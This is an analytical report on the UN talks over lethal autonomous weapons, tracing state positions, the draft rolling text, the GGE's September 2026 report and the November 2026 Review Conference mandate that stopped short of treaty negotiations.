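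The United States gave a softer answer in 2023, saying that the time was "not right" to negotiate a binding instrument and that states should first clarify how existing humanitarian law applies. It had submitted draft articles for this purpose with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By 2025 it objected to global governance of military AI in principle. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down outcome of the November 2026 Geneva conference to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

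The American military is also reorganising itself around autonomy, so it will have more to lose from a strict treaty each year. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November, nine days after the conference closed, that sets a target for the new command to begin operating by October 2027. The command is meant to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. Many drones have human pilots, so its creation doesn't show that the United States will remove people from targeting decisions, and the country never promised to renounce autonomous weapons.

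The United Kingdom has likewise argued that existing law is sufficient. Its 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that work without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording lets the government judge what each context requires, though it sounds close to Guterres's demand for human control.

India regards the CCW as the proper forum and binding rules as premature. Its position on landmines may help explain why. In the 2023 committee meeting, it supported eliminating them eventually, but abstained on the landmine resolution and stressed the defence needs of states with long borders. A government that keeps mines for this reason is unlikely to give up autonomous border defences early. Israel, which abstained in 2024, also considers existing law adequate and points to the possible benefits of more precise weapons. Shortly before the 2026 conference, *Diese vier Staaten blockieren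 Killerroboter-Verbot* in the Austrian newspaper Heute listed India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules.

Israeli industry has made the Harpy since the 1990s, before the debate over autonomous weapons began. The drone searches for radar signals after launch and dives onto the source. China, India, South Korea and Türkiye have bought it.

Türkiye's position is harder to reconcile with its practice. It told the committee that lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control are undesirable and conflict with humanitarian law, but it abstained because it feared a competing process and wanted the weapons defined first. In 2021, UN experts on Libya reported that weapons including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer has said the drone needs a human to approve an attack.

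Ukraine abstained in 2024 and is not listed among the replies in Guterres's report. It has an obvious interest in autonomous weapons because Russia jams its drones' links to their operators. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained. I suspect they did so out of the same fear of Russia that turned all of them except Romania against the landmine treaty.

### China's narrow ban

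In 2023 China told the committee that it favours a binding ban on "fully autonomous weapons systems" when conditions are right and states have agreed what such weapons are. It still abstained on the draft, because it thought an Assembly process would damage the CCW and because the text sometimes omitted the word "lethal", which in China's view confused two different categories of weapon.

The ban it has in mind would cover very little. In papers to the GGE in 2018 and 2022, China described the weapons in question by five features:

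1. They carry enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

The ban would cover only weapons with all five features. The Harpy would be exempt because it attacks only radars. A drone that hunts people until its battery runs out would also be exempt, even with no radio link, as long as its software did not learn after launch. The fourth feature alone would make a weapon illegal under existing law. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so China could sign such a ban without giving up anything useful.

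### Supporters of a treaty

Austria, Brazil and Mexico were among the 21 sponsors of the 2025 draft, according to the United Nations text. Austria hosted an international conference in Vienna in 2024 to build support for a treaty. In February 2023, Mexico and other Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations on binding prohibitions and regulations at a meeting in Belén, Costa Rica.

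Brazil, which chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, gave the clearest account of the split. It said governments that expect the technology to advance faster than diplomacy want to move directly to a treaty, while those that hope to build the weapons want to understand what the weapons can do before accepting limits. Brazil had refused to take part in the separate process that produced the cluster munitions treaty, partly because that process bypassed the CCW. It has evidently become less patient with the Geneva talks since then. In August 2024 it said there that the consensus rule "should not be an excuse" for delay and that states should explore "all avenues".

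Egypt went further in the committee than most supporters. Its delegate argued that even if an algorithm could work out what is legal, it "can never determine what is ethical". He blamed the lack of progress on states that believe they can keep their dominance in the technology.

Pakistan wants a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations. It voted for the 2023 resolution and said other UN bodies could complement the Geneva work. But it objects in principle to important arms treaties made outside the UN framework, and it told the same meeting that landmines were "an integral part" of its defence. A treaty that left out India would be of little use to Pakistan, which is probably another reason it prefers a forum where India takes part.

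### Why a yes vote does not commit a state to a ban

Australia voted for the 2023 resolution but said the time was "not yet right" to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States did the same. Both were voting for a report that might help the Geneva talks. Later resolutions also called for so little that a government could approve them while opposing a ban or favouring one as narrow as China's.

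Voting for a resolution that supports an existing treaty does not commit a state to the treaty. On the day of the first autonomous weapons vote, China also voted for resolutions supporting the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, neither of which it has joined. To accept a ban, a government has to sign and ratify the treaty or formally join it another way, usually with its parliament's approval. It then has to change what its armed forces buy and do.

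Agreeing to negotiate is a stronger commitment than voting for a resolution, and fewer states have made it. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text, the GGE chair's draft elements. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is still far below the 164 states that voted for resolution 80/57, partly because many UN members do not belong to the CCW. But more than 50 of the CCW's 128 parties had not said they were ready to negotiate on that text either.

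## Why did the Geneva talks produce no treaty by the end of 2026?

The Geneva talks produced no treaty because the CCW's parties never agreed to negotiate one. In 2023 they told their experts only to draft possible contents for an agreement by the end of 2026. When the parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft, Russia, the United States and others resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even under the fastest proposal, a draft treaty would have been ready a year after Guterres's deadline.

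### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

The consensus rule covers meeting agendas, the GGE's mandate and reports, and the text of any protocol. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore stop negotiations from starting, without waiting to reject a finished text.

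A ban can create stigma even for countries that don't join it. Governments that plan to rely on autonomous weapons probably want to avoid that stigma, which would explain why they block a protocol they could decline to join.

### A mandate that did not fit the deadline

By 2018, after four years of talks, the GGE had only its ten possible principles, and it added an eleventh in 2019. In 2023 it added that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but neither this nor the principles were binding.

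In November 2023, four months after Guterres set his deadline, the parties gave the GGE a new mandate to agree by consensus on the "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded this wording in *Chair's summary* (2024). Elements are parts such as a definition or a prohibition, and the mandate left the instrument's legal form open.

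According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, the GGE had to report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026, though the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. Meeting Guterres's deadline would have required the experts to finish a year early and the parties to agree at once to negotiate, then complete a treaty within about twelve months. If the experts used all their time, the parties would consider negotiations only six weeks before the deadline.

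In den Bosch said in March 2026 that the deadline was outside the talks' remit and that governments would realistically miss it, ThePrint reported. Opening the GGE's last session in August, he described its task as "nothing less, but also nothing more" than the mandate required, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

### The rolling text

In den Bosch presented the first rolling text in August 2024 and revised it repeatedly. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set its target parameters in advance or it could be used merely to damage objects.

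The draft took the two-tier approach. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibited attacks on civilians, and the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Most of this restated existing law. The restrictions on other autonomous weapons were more specific, but the draft said only that states "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures such as these:

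- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes;
- preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the operation;
- making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keeping the weapon inside a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

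In 2024, several delegations had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the draft did not include one. The advice to attack only military objects would have discouraged such weapons without prohibiting them.

The December 2025 draft was already weaker than the first one. The first, which in den Bosch proposed in 2024, would have prohibited weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement", which is close to what Guterres wanted. It would also have required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Under the December draft, human judgement and control were still "needed" to keep the use of a weapon lawful, but a weapon that lacked them was no longer prohibited for that reason alone. The requirement for predictable and explainable effects was also gone. A few delegations had objected that such notions are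 not part of humanitarian law.

### What the GGE removed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report late on 4 September 2026. The report excludes weapons from its characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons if the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. It keeps the advice to limit targets, area and duration, and to put the weapons under responsible human command. It also advises that states be able to stop the weapons where feasible.

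Much else had gone. The ICRC said that the prohibition on unpredictable weapons did not survive despite broad support, and that the GGE had managed only to confirm general principles of humanitarian law, 日本時事新聞 reports. Delegates described other losses the following week at a preparatory meeting, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. Panama missed practical guidance on human judgement and control, and any mention of ethics. France listed four subjects that needed more work:

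- legal reviews of modified weapons;
- limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission;
- the technical details of testing;
- how to apply accountability in practice.

The December draft had covered all of these in some form.

Austria blamed a few delegations, which it did not name, for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The American delegate said the experts had run out of time on some issues, including reviews of modified weapons. These explanations are compatible, since late objections use up time.

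In den Bosch called the report "monumental", and it did follow years in which states could not agree on what they were discussing. But some governments gave little legal weight even to the wording that remained. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards, and that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

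### The Review Conference

Procedure had obstructed CCW meetings before. A year earlier, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) said it had been hard to find a country willing to preside over the Review Conference, and called this unsurprising because some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually took the job. Australia (2025), writing for dozens of governments, expressed deep concern about attempts to exclude observers.

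On the opening day, 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda and to observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that Russia kept the observers out. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), citing Euronews, says only that Russia objected to their participation. The parties got around the deadlock by meeting informally. The official final document confirms that they never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name the states responsible.

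日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the decision the parties eventually took:

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
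| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary. The point about speed resembles Guterres's complaint in Lisbon about treaties, but it is less persuasive because the Americans wanted three years just to write a first version. The seven countries on the opposing side replied that the parties should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions.

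Others took positions between them. The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open. France suggested a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts. Russia's foreign ministry called it "premature" to develop any restrictions or bans.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the last two days comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty. He reports that a clear majority had backed the 2028 protocol early in the week, and describes how the drafts then changed:

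1. By Thursday evening, the working draft had brackets around its main provisions to show disagreement. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.
3. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
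4. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the draft told states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 it told them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Press reports support the outline. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes Russia repeatedly objecting on Friday and Russian and American delegates crowding around Thöni as time ran out. But it describes that day's draft as a non-binding deal, which is hard to reconcile with a framework protocol, though Reuters may have seen a different version. NPR reported that negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30.

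The loss of the word "protocol" was probably the most damaging change for treaty supporters. It came before the argument over "negotiate", so by 2:00 they could at best have won negotiations on a text whose legal force was unknown.

Løvold attributes the final change to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. But supporters had made the earlier concessions to win over the United States as well. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom also resisted binding rules. So the conference would probably not have agreed to negotiate a protocol even without Russia. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

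### The new mandate and two readings of it

The parties endorsed the September elements and told the GGE to turn them into an instrument, again "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The GGE must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

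The GGE will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties that November, and its report is due at their 2028 meeting. The group must conduct its work and adopt the report by consensus, so any one party can block a recommendation for a protocol.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, though it saw a strong signal in the number of states that had wanted negotiations. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement".

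The official text does not fully support either side's account. The mandate describes the instrument's subject matter, and the United States did not get the explicitly non-binding text or the five years it wanted, so Løvold overstates the case in writing that the instrument has "no clear content" and that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. The Swiss description fits the procedure better than the substance. The GGE has moved from listing elements to writing the instrument, in two years instead of three, but the parties made no progress on whether the rules will be binding, the question that divided them all week.

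### What the count of 98 states measures

The conference's outcome looks especially meagre given the reported support for a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Reuters wrote of "some 100 states". The figure is a tally of positions rather than votes, and some descriptions of it include both states that favoured a binding protocol and those merely open to one.

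Such tallies can also include governments that said nothing themselves. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks, counts both individual statements and those made for a group, such as the African parties to the CCW. Its other figures show how much the number depends on the question:

- 130 states have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument, whether or not they belong to the CCW.
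- 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had said by September 2026 that they would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Some of these had not explicitly backed a binding instrument.
- Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the GGE's March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

The figure of 98 is therefore evidence that a large majority was willing to consider binding rules, but not of how many would accept a particular ban or sign a treaty that the main military powers had rejected.

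### Negotiating without a veto

In September, Panama suggested a way to use that majority within the CCW. It asked the parties to explore Article 8, which lets a majority of them call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties ready to negotiate could call one if they all agreed to. But this might only postpone the problem, because the conference would have to decide whether it could adopt a protocol without consensus.

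The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. In November 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked an earlier Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate binding rules on cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. They did not get it, and Norway then launched the separate process that produced the 2008 treaty. Four of those six countries, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, were also among the seven that proposed the one-year route in 2026.

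A separate process, or one in the General Assembly, could decide by majority vote. Supporters could then restore what the GGE removed and add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Løvold argues that states serious about the problem now have no choice but to take such a route.

The United States, Russia, Israel and probably China and India would stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without these countries would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. A CCW protocol would not necessarily solve this, since Russia could refuse to join that too, but the CCW offers a chance to write rules that the military powers might accept. Russia seems unlikely to accept them, because it sees no case for new restrictions. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are more likely to, since they object to binding rules but have taken part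 in drafting others.

Some of the 98 states also might not join a breakaway process. In September, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Supporters of a breakaway process would need to persuade governments like South Africa's that two more years in Geneva were unlikely to produce a treaty.
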